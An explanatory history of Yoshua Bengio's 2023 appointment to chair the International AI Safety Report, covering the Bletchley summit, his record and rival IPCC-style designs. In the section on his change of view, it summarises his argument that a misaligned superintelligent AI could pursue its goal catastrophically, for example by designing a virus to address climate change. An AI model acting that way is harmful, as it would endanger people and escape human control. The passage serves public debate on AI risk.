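# The choice of Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report

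## The summit, the report and the appointment in brief

At the AI Safety Summit on 2 November 2023, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had agreed to chair an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The summit was a two-day meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park in England. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, introduced Bengio as a "Turing Prize Winner" and "godfather of AI". Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind most current AI systems. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that he founded. By late 2023 he was also one of the most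 prominent scientists warning that AI could do catastrophic harm.

The report was first called the "State of the Science" report. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement issued the same day, called for a summary of the best existing research on the most capable AI models and a list of areas where more research was needed. Bengio was not to produce new research or make recommendations on policy or regulation. The report was for the governments represented at Bletchley, and policymakers more generally, who would receive it before the next summit. A group of academics would write it with him, an Expert Advisory Panel of people from the participating countries would advise him, and the UK would provide the secretariat, the staff who run the operation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which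 handles AI policy for the UK government, commissioned him.

### The summit and who attended it

The UK called the summit to settle next steps on the safety of "frontier AI". The governments present defined the term in a joint statement of 1 November, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Frontier AI meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best ones then in existence, as well as narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category once newer models overtake it. This is one reason for wanting a report that is kept up to date.

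In the Declaration, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The text does not mention a report or a chair, both of which came a day later as a way of acting on the resolution.

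About 150 people from governments, industry, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), where "chair" refers to the UK as host, not Bengio. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the confirmed organisations, along with Alibaba and Tencent from China. Both of Bengio's institutions, Mila and the Université de Montréal, were also represented at the summit, which ended with his appointment.

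The UK Government counted 28 participating countries for the Declaration but 29 for the decision about the report. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), its announcement of the Declaration, gives the figure as 28 countries plus the European Union. Many accounts use that figure. The Independent reported 28 countries "in attendance", and the Australian Government described Australia as one of 28 signatories. The UK Government's statement on the report, published one day later, has an attached list of 29 states and the EU. The extra state is Mexico, and neither document gives a reason for the difference.

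Later documents give a third figure, 30. Writing about the report in 2024 in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio traced his mandate to a resolution of 30 countries, plus representatives of the EU and the UN. The thirtieth country is more likely to be New Zealand than the EU, since Bengio mentions the EU separately. UK officials included New Zealand in their list of expected governments on 31 October 2023, but it is on neither of the lists from the summit. It joined the Declaration in October 2024. This doesn't change the substance much, but a phrase such as "30 nations agreed" is less precise than it looks.

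### What a scientific assessment is

When the UK announced the appointment, it described the planned report as a "scientific assessment of existing research". In a scientific assessment, experts read the published research on a question that matters to governments, judge how strong the evidence is, and explain to non-specialists where researchers agree and disagree. They run no experiments of their own. An ordinary literature review involves some of the same work, but it is usually written for other researchers and has to meet a journal's requirements. An assessment is written for officials, who have often asked for it and who comment on drafts.

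The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. Scientists from many countries write its reports without pay, outside experts and governments review the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That last step is slow and sometimes bitter, but it gives the summary much of its authority, because governments cannot easily disown findings they have approved.

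Sunak said that his proposal was inspired by the way governments set up the IPCC "to reach international science consensus". Like the IPCC's reports, the AI report summarises research without prescribing policy, but the institutional arrangements differ. The IPCC's member governments elect its chair, whereas the UK commissioned Bengio. A full cycle of IPCC reports takes years, but Bengio had about six months to produce a first version. Because AI research moves so fast, the UK's rules also allowed the report to cite high-quality work that had not been peer reviewed.

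### The report's names and dates

The report has had three main names, and the older ones still appear on official pages and in press coverage.

- 2 November 2023: Sunak announces the "State of the Science" report and its chair.
- 1 February 2024: the UK renames it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, in the UK Government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, and presents the members of the advisory panel.
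- 17 May 2024: the interim report comes out, days before a summit in Seoul. The second name has by now settled into a slightly different form, that of the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
- 29 January 2025: the first full report appears under the third and present name, as the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), ahead of a summit in Paris.
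- 3 February 2026: the second full report follows, shortly before a summit in India; the date comes from PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

In November 2023, Sunak announced that Bengio would chair "the inaugural report". By January 2025, the UK Government had agreed with the participating countries that he would stay on for another year, and he later chaired the 2026 edition too. Nobody had publicly promised him more than the first report when he was chosen, which matters when judging the original choice by the later ones.

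### Why the choice of a chair can matter

The choice of chair can make a difference even to a summary of other people's research. Research on AI risk is uneven and much of it is in dispute, so somebody has to decide what to include and how much weight to give it. Under the rules in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording of the final version.

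Recruitment is the least visible of these powers. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers who guide them. Under the rules, experts should come from "across a breadth of views", but the chair judges what breadth requires. A chair who worries mainly about losing control of AI will tend to know different people from one who has spent a career on discrimination by algorithms. The resulting group need not be one-sided. The senior advisers listed in the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, and also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about forecasts of catastrophe.

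Participants at Bletchley disagreed about which risks should come first. Some argued that the effects of AI on democracy, human rights and equality were already urgent, while the summit's official focus was on frontier AI. The interim report tried to cover both. Bengio described it as taking "a broad view on AI safety", from biased and toxic output through disinformation to loss of control. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio wrote that this followed extensive consultation, and that a narrower report would better complement a new UN scientific panel on AI, so the change should not be read as his personal preference. Still, he had ultimate responsibility for the edition, and a minister would get a rather different picture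 of AI risk from the narrower report than from a broader one.

The chair's influence is perhaps greatest over how the report describes disagreement. For example, the UK Government, summarising the interim report, wrote that experts "have different views" on whether humanity losing control of AI could end in catastrophe. That is accurate but very noncommittal. Another chair might have presented the same dispute as a mainstream position with a few dissenters, or as a warning from leading scientists that others had failed to answer. The report is meant for readers without technical training, who have little means of telling which description is fair.

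The chair and the secretariat must seek consensus among the members of the advisory panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee to the panel therefore cannot block a sentence. In the IPCC's line-by-line approval, a determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others find wording it will accept. The Bletchley design thus gives its chair more freedom than one might expect from the comparison with the IPCC. It also makes the choice of chair more consequential, since fewer people can overrule that person afterwards.

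The UK published these rules on 1 February 2024, three months after the appointment, and according to the UK Government, the chair and the advisory panel agreed them. The rules are good evidence of the power Bengio came to have, but much weaker evidence of the power Sunak or any other leader at Bletchley believed they were giving him on 2 November 2023, when the public terms were a few paragraphs long.

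Official descriptions of who chose Bengio differed even on the day the appointment was announced. In its statement on the report, the UK Government wrote that the UK, as host, "has commissioned" him. In a press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, it wrote that "countries have agreed" he would lead the work. Both can be true, since one government may have picked him and the rest accepted the name, with or without discussion. But a commission from the UK and a joint decision by 29 states and the EU would carry different authority and divide responsibility for the choice differently.

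The other question is how people outside the decision understood it. Bengio's scientific standing would have qualified him to chair almost any report on AI, but he had also taken a public position on the risks this one was to assess. An observer in November 2023 could have seen him as an eminent scientist appointed to summarise a literature, or seen his appointment as a sign that governments had come to share his alarm.

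## Bengio's record before the appointment, 2018 to October 2023

What Bengio had said and done before the summit can support both readings of the appointment. He had worked on AI ethics and policy since about 2017, but had publicly warned of catastrophe for only about seven months. Almost all of this was public by 2 November 2023, so UK officials could have known it. This does not show that they read it or gave it any weight.

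### Deep learning and early policy work

Bengio began working on neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numerical settings, and "deep learning" uses networks with many layers. He received his doctorate from McGill University in 1991, held research posts at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993, where he stayed. His work on attention, a method by which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, led to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and the other large language models he would assess as chair.

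His scientific standing was hardly in doubt. In the biography attached to *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), his submission to a US Senate hearing, he listed a fellowship of the Royal Society of London from 2020 and the French Legion of Honour. He also described himself as the world's most cited computer scientist in 2022 by h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 100 if 100 of their papers have at least 100 citations each.)

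Bengio came to policy work through ethics. As companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began discussing its ethical and legal limits with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. These discussions led to the December 2018 Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical principles that he helped to steer, according to *Montreal’s Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* (Hemmadi, 2023). From 2020 to 2022 he led the working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative linked to the OECD. In Canada he co-chaired the innovation minister's advisory council on AI and urged lawmakers to pass Bill C-27, which contained the government's proposed AI law.

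In these years he spoke mostly about discrimination, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies. Someone who knew only this part of his record would have expected him to give AI's present harms at least as much attention as its future ones.

### The change of view in 2023

Before 2023 Bengio largely shared the opinion he would soon argue against. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of AI systems whose goals did not match their own. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had understood the argument without taking it to heart. Human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away", and he had thought the field was on a good course and needed only adjustments,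 such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did, and he saw clear progress in reasoning when GPT-4 followed in March 2023. As far as he could tell, this progress had come from more computing power and more or better training, without any new principle. He had also spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they lacked, so he had some reason to believe the gap might soon close. TIME, which interviewed him in August 2023, described a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and an adjustment that lasted all winter and much of the spring.

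In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, and called the new range a 95% confidence interval. The August essay gives the same range, but with 90% confidence and for human-level AI. The mismatch suggests a rough personal judgement more than a calculation, which is fairly normal in this field. But the range is narrow for such an uncertain question. Taken at face value, the June figure left a 5% chance that superhuman AI would arrive before 2028, after 2043, or never.

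A shorter timeline doesn't by itself imply danger, and Bengio argued for the danger separately in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023. He started from the premise that the brain is a biological machine, so people could in principle build a machine as intelligent as a human. He then assumed that a computer with human learning abilities would outdo humans, because it could copy itself onto other machines and pool what the copies learned. Researchers already know how to train systems that pursue goals. Somebody could therefore eventually build a superintelligent one, and if its goals did not reliably include human well-being, it might do catastrophic harm in pursuing them. His example was an AI that, told to fix climate change, designs a virus to kill much of the human population.

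Bengio accepted the objection that the harm might not happen, but replied that nobody yet knew how to align such a system well enough with human values, so caution was the better policy. If its premises hold, the argument shows that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is.

### What he signed and what he asked for

On 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause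 quickly. Bengio's name came first in the published selection of prominent signatories.

Bengio explained his decision to sign soon afterwards in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that he had only slim hopes of companies complying. He also rejected the idea that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity. At this point he was more worried about people using such models for harm, above all for political manipulation. He made a fuller case about loss of control in May.

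On 30 May he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, law or regulator, which probably helps to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement is strong evidence of how seriously Bengio took the risk, but gives almost no indication of what he wanted done about it.

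His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July was far more specific. Bengio asked for companies and people with access to highly capable systems to be licensed, and for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to be registered. He wanted strict requirements or bans on very advanced systems of the kinds known to risk developing their own goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Criminal law would back the bans. He also called for an international treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He praised the UK's AI taskforce as "a good example" of how to start, and later joined its advisory board. He had therefore publicly endorsed part of the UK government's policy before it commissioned him in November.

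On 24 October 2023, eight days before the summit opened, Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues published a short paper calling for more spending on AI safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It also asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared. The paper said that present harms and future risks were not a question of "either/or", but that scrutiny was most urgent for frontier models.

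### The disagreement among the laureates

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not co-write the paper, and IT Brew (2023) reported that he had not signed the extinction statement either. On the day of the appointment, Hemmadi noted that LeCun had "pushed back" against the warnings and recommendations of his two fellow laureates.

Bengio told the Senate that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He said that he and LeCun believed current systems still lacked something needed for reasoning, whereas Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. This account calls for some caution because Bengio was one party to a dispute describing another's opinion.

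LeCun objected mainly to the inference that an intelligent system would be dangerous. In public debates that year, including one against Bengio in Toronto in June, he argued that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate. He said people would build future systems around objectives and limits they had chosen, and would make them safer through ordinary engineering, as they had with jet engines. He also thought that the language models of the time understood too little of the physical world, and planned too poorly, to show what superhuman machines would be like. On that view, it was premature to restrict research for fear of a machine that nobody yet knew how to design.

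Bengio had already answered some arguments of this kind in his June FAQ, where he wrote the questions in the voice of an unnamed sceptic. The sceptic compared work on unknown AI risks to drawing up rules for aeroplane safety before the Wright brothers. Bengio replied that he used to think the same way, but that with over 100 million people using the new systems, the world was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He added that governments were slow to make rules and so had to begin early. He agreed with the sceptic that current AI was missing fundamental pieces, but said that very large sums were now going into finding them.

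No experiment available in 2023 could have settled the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio, which was largely about the burden of proof. LeCun wanted to see a plausible design for a dangerous system before anyone restricted research, while Bengio wanted developers to show that their systems were safe before training them. Any of the three laureates would have chaired the report having already taken part in that argument.

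### Standing across borders

In August 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named Bengio to a new Scientific Advisory Board. The UK Government mentioned this seat in its press release on his appointment as chair.

In October he convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao, another Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released a joint statement on 31 October, the day before the summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, among them Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK Government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

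The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted operators to be required to shut down every copy of a system immediately if it crossed certain "red lines". They too called on leading developers to devote one-third of their research spending to safety, and they asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

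A chair who could get Chinese and Western scientists to sign one text was clearly useful for a report addressed to governments on both sides. The meeting is weaker evidence about scientific opinion, because people who accept an invitation to a dialogue on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to be worried already. The statement shows that scientists in both China and the West shared the concern, but not how common it was on either side.

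### Signs of neutrality and of a settled view

Bengio's own writing contains much that one would want from a neutral chair. He began the FAQ by saying he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He opened his post on rogue AI by acknowledging "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about loss of control. When he explained why he signed the pause letter, he distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great moral weight to the far future, and called shorter-term harms "much more tangible". The August essay is largely a plea for humility, in which he asked people on both sides, himself included, to look for bias in their own thinking.

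The FAQ even offers a way to take the disagreement apart. Bengio asked experts for four probabilities:

- P_A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: if so, somebody will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- P_C: if so, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P_D: existing defences will protect us even if one of these things happens.

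The risk of catastrophe, absent new regulation, is then roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The middle term is the chance of at least one of the two failures, if they are independent. In a hypothetical example, an expert who puts all four probabilities at 50% gets a risk of about 19%. Another who agrees on the rest but is 99% sure the defences will work gets about 0.4%. Bengio suggested averaging the results from many experts' answers. A sceptic and a pessimist could use such a poll to find out which assumption they disagree on, which is quite close to the job of a scientific assessment.

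On other matters Bengio had firmly concluded that researchers "do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", that the danger was serious enough for governments to act at once, and that the right measures included licences, bans and a treaty. By his own account, he held these views while still undecided about how likely a catastrophe was. They can be reconciled with his pleas for humility because his August essay argued that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers should take precautions while still uncertain.

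The State of the Science report was to make no policy recommendations, so as chair Bengio would have to avoid policy, the subject he was most committed to. His belief that even a small chance of extinction justifies large precautions could still affect how many pages the report gave to that risk.

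## Rival designs for an expert body on AI, 2018 to October 2023

By the time Sunak announced a chair, governments had been discussing an expert panel on AI for more than five years. Politicians, academics and technology executives had proposed at least six designs, most modelled on the IPCC. The designs differed over who should pick the experts, how often they should report and how large a role companies should have, and none named a person to lead the body.

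### The French and Canadian panel

French president Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released his country's AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. On 7 June, Canada and France called for an "international study group" of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wanted the group to work independently, with support from a small permanent structure. A task force was to settle the details by the end of the year.

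In December they announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the version published by the Government of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", with no fixed schedule. It could study almost anything to do with AI, including scientific advances, the future of work, human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity. It was also supposed to guide the development of AI policy, which the UK later told Bengio not to do.

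By May 2019 the plan had more structure but still no named leader. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts. Those that had expressed interest included the UK, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, New Zealand and the EU. Participants would have to commit to shared values, including human rights and democratic institutions. China would have found this condition awkward, and the sponsors do not seem to have sought its membership.

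The plan had critics from the start. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed it in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI*. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published in the journal *Nature*, was more favorable but called for safeguards against "undue influence" on the group.

The United States was the bigger obstacle. Just over a year after the December announcement, WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that the panel had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI and that every G7 country except the US supported it. American officials feared that too much focus on regulation would hamper innovation. They dropped their opposition in May 2020. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology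 officer, said he and his colleagues had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body". He also presented the partnership as a check on China's approach to AI.

That is one negotiator's account, and he had an interest in claiming a concession. But it suggests why governments might accept an expert body more readily if it stayed out of policy. It is unknown whether anyone in London had this episode in mind three years later.

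Fourteen countries and the EU founded the partnership on 15 June 2020. According to the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montréal and Paris supported the experts' projects. Its highest body was a council that included government ministers. The founders had started with the IPCC as their model, but they created a body for joint research and pilot projects, without regular assessments of the science.

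The launch also shows that officials and journalists already thought highly of Bengio. Science Business, in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, called him the group's "star recruit" and reported hopes that his presence would give it immediate credibility. He was to co-chair only one of its four working groups, all of them under a ministers' council and a steering committee. Even so, this international body on AI gained some of its standing from his name more than three years before the UK government chose him as chair.

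### Proposals from July to September 2023

The success of ChatGPT revived the idea of an IPCC for AI, now with more attention to the most capable models. In July 2023, researchers including Bengio outlined a "Commission on Frontier AI" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). This intergovernmental body would bring experts together for "rigorous and comprehensive assessments". The paper suggested the IPCC, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol as possible models.

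Despite its name, the commission would have covered more than the dangers of frontier models. Its possible topics included AI for sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, the distribution of benefits, and capabilities with both civilian and military or criminal uses. Bengio had therefore put his name to a broader assessment than the one he later agreed to chair, though the commission remained an academic proposal.

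Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the G20 summit on 10 September 2023 that the world would need "a similar body to the IPCC" for AI, with additional outreach to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). She repeated the call to the European Parliament three days later, saying she wanted "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table" to study both the risks of AI and its benefits for humanity (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*).

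Von der Leyen did not explain in either speech who would appoint the members or how often they would report, and she proposed no chair. But she made the idea respectable at a high political level, seven weeks before the summit. In the second speech she quoted the one-sentence extinction statement that Bengio and Hinton had signed in May. No separate European body followed, and the EU took part in the Bletchley report instead.

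### October 2023, day by day

On 3 October Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said that the meeting was not about setting up a single new international institution. This made a permanent IPCC for AI an unlikely outcome at Bletchley, but did not rule out a report by a temporary group of experts.

The UK was circulating such a plan soon afterwards. On 19 October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft summit communiqué dated 16 October and other papers that UK officials had sent to participants. One of the accompanying papers proposed a panel of academics from different countries who would compile an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts, and the panel would summarise existing research rather than produce its own. The proposal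 therefore contained the later report's name and much of its method two weeks before the announcement.

The Financial Times also reported on the plan that day and described the academics as a rotating group. Milligan and Deutsch mentioned annual reports and national nominations but not rotation, so the evidence for rotation is weaker than for the other features. The detail may have come from a different document or a conversation with an official, and it is unclear whether the experts would have changed every year.

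Also on 19 October, the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what they were being urged to regulate. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), which would regularly evaluate the state of AI, its risks and likely timelines. The panel would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, because they thought a more active role brought conflicts of interest.

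Suleyman and Schmidt were unusually specific about who should lead the panel. They wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead it "rather than political appointees or diplomats". They also hoped that AI companies would report to it voluntarily, before any law required them to. Where companies withheld information, the panel would collect whatever was public.

UK officials had already sent their own proposal to participants when this article appeared, so the UK probably did not take the idea for its report from the article, despite the resemblance. Suleyman or Schmidt could have spoken to officials earlier, or could have heard about the draft and written in support of it, but there is no evidence of either. The IPCC was an obvious enough model that several people could have chosen it independently.

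Sunak made the plan public himself on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said he would propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science report". He again cited the IPCC. He gave no schedule for the report, although the earlier papers had proposed an annual one, and he did not mention a chair.

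Sunak argued in the same speech that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not work together without one. He opposed rushing to regulate, asking how the UK could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A panel report that summarised the science without recommending rules fitted that position well. Like von der Leyen, he quoted the extinction statement, but he added that some experts thought humans would never lose control of AI in this way. He also said that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

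He also announced a national AI Safety Institute that day. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) suggested that the institute might eventually become the precursor of an independent, IPCC-like body. It also described stronger models that others had proposed. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor access to the inputs needed for advanced AI. One like the International Civil Aviation Organization would certify that states met common standards, and members could then restrict AI trade with states that did not. Both agencies would have needed powers that no government was offering at Bletchley.

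In New York, also on 26 October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He had appointed its 39 members himself, to serve "in their personal capacity" rather than as government representatives. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he spoke of misinformation, bias, surveillance and the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries. He said one could see the danger "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". He also put much more weight than Sunak on what AI could do for developing countries.

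The UN body was to do some of the same work as the British panel. Its tasks included "building a global scientific consensus on risks and challenges", according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023). But it was also to recommend how the world should govern AI, with preliminary proposals due by the end of 2023 and final ones by the summer of 2024. The UK plan differed mainly by focusing on frontier AI and avoiding recommendations.

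The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) does not name a chair. The list includes serving ministers, executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and critics of the industry such as Abeba Birhane. Bengio is not on it, but he was a member of Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, which Guterres expected the new body to consult.

The new body met for the first time on 27 October. On the same day the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a fuller version of the IPAIS proposal. Suleyman and Schmidt now had five co-authors, among them Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Ian Bremmer, whom Guterres had appointed to the UN body a day earlier. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out seven design principles:

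- Global engagement: experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere trust the research.
- Science-led and expert-driven: the analysis is independent of opinion and commercial bias.
- Focused: the panel deals with safety and security and leaves other subjects to other bodies.
- Impartial: it protects companies' intellectual property, so that all the major developers are comfortable sharing details with it.
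- Minimal entanglement with politics: it has no power to regulate or make policy.
- Internationally recognised benchmarks: it helps to develop common measures of AI progress.
- Independent: it has a stable funding base of its own.

The fourth principle is a slightly odd definition of impartiality. Amodei and Suleyman both ran companies whose models the panel would assess, and they had an obvious interest in protecting trade secrets. The principle also addresses a real problem, because such companies held much of the relevant information and nobody could yet compel them to share it.

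Suleyman and colleagues left three questions for further discussion: how their proposed body would be funded, how it would be governed and how it would win broad international support. They therefore had no procedure for choosing a chair, and they suggested no candidate.

### The designs compared

| Design | Proposed by | Who would choose the experts or leaders | How often it would report | What became of it |
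|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI, 2018 | France and Canada | Not settled in the 2018 plan | When members asked | Became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 |
| IPCC-like body, September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen | Not stated | Not stated | No separate body; the EU joined the Bletchley report |
| "State of the science" panel, mid-October 2023 | UK officials | Countries at the summit | Every year | Sunak proposed a version on 26 October |
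| Global expert panel, 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Countries and organisations at the summit | Not stated | Agreed in altered form on 2 November |
| UN advisory body, 26 October 2023 | António Guterres | The secretary-general | Preliminary and final recommendations by summer 2024 | Recommended a permanent UN scientific panel |
| IPAIS, October 2023 | Suleyman, Schmidt and others | Left open, but scientists would lead | "Regularly" | Governments at Bletchley chose a report instead |

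The UN body had the clearest successor. In its final recommendations, it called for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and governments included both in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 after a negotiation led by Costa Rica and Spain, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called "arduous". The UN process took almost two years to produce a panel and nearly three to produce its first report, whereas Bengio's group published an interim report in about six months.

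### From a panel of nominees to a report with a chair

The plan of 2 November kept several features of the October designs. Governments would nominate experts, the subject was frontier AI, and the report would summarise research without recommending policy. Sunak's idea that organisations should nominate people also survived. The advisory panel has places for the UN, the OECD and the EU alongside 30 countries, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice.

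The nominees' role had changed. In the papers that Milligan and Deutsch described, the nominated academics were to compile the report, and in Sunak's speech the panel was to publish it. Under the plan of 2 November, the nominees would advise and a separate group of academics would write the report. In its summary of the summit, the UK Government therefore described Bengio as chair of the report's "writing group".

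Separating the writers from the national nominees gave the chair much of his importance, because somebody had to recruit the writers and answer for the text. If the nominees, about 30 of them, had written the report together, they might have elected one of their own to lead them, or divided the work so that nobody had much control. The separation also made the work more manageable, since a small team can draft faster than a large committee.

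No published source explains when or why officials made the change. It first appeared in public between 26 October and 2 November, but Sunak's description at the Royal Society was only one sentence long, so officials may already have had a fuller arrangement in mind. On 2 November Sunak presented the result as the "truly global expert panel" he had proposed the week before and said that "the whole international community has agreed", but did not mention that the panel would now be advising someone else.

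Other proposed features were absent from what the countries at Bletchley agreed. They did not found a permanent organisation of the kind that Suleyman and colleagues wanted, which was consistent with Clifford's statement a month earlier. The statement of 2 November did not promise an annual report, although the full reports in 2025 and 2026 came close to an annual schedule. It also did not provide for a rotating group of scientists, which would have made it harder for any one scientist to shape several editions, as Bengio later did.

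The report also gave up independent funding and relied on a single government, the UK, an arrangement that the IPAIS principles had tried to rule out. This saved time because the participating governments did not have to negotiate a shared budget, but it meant that some of the independence the institution lacked had to come from Bengio's personal reputation. A well-known scientist with a secure university post was therefore more useful as its chair than he would have been as the head of a self-financing body.

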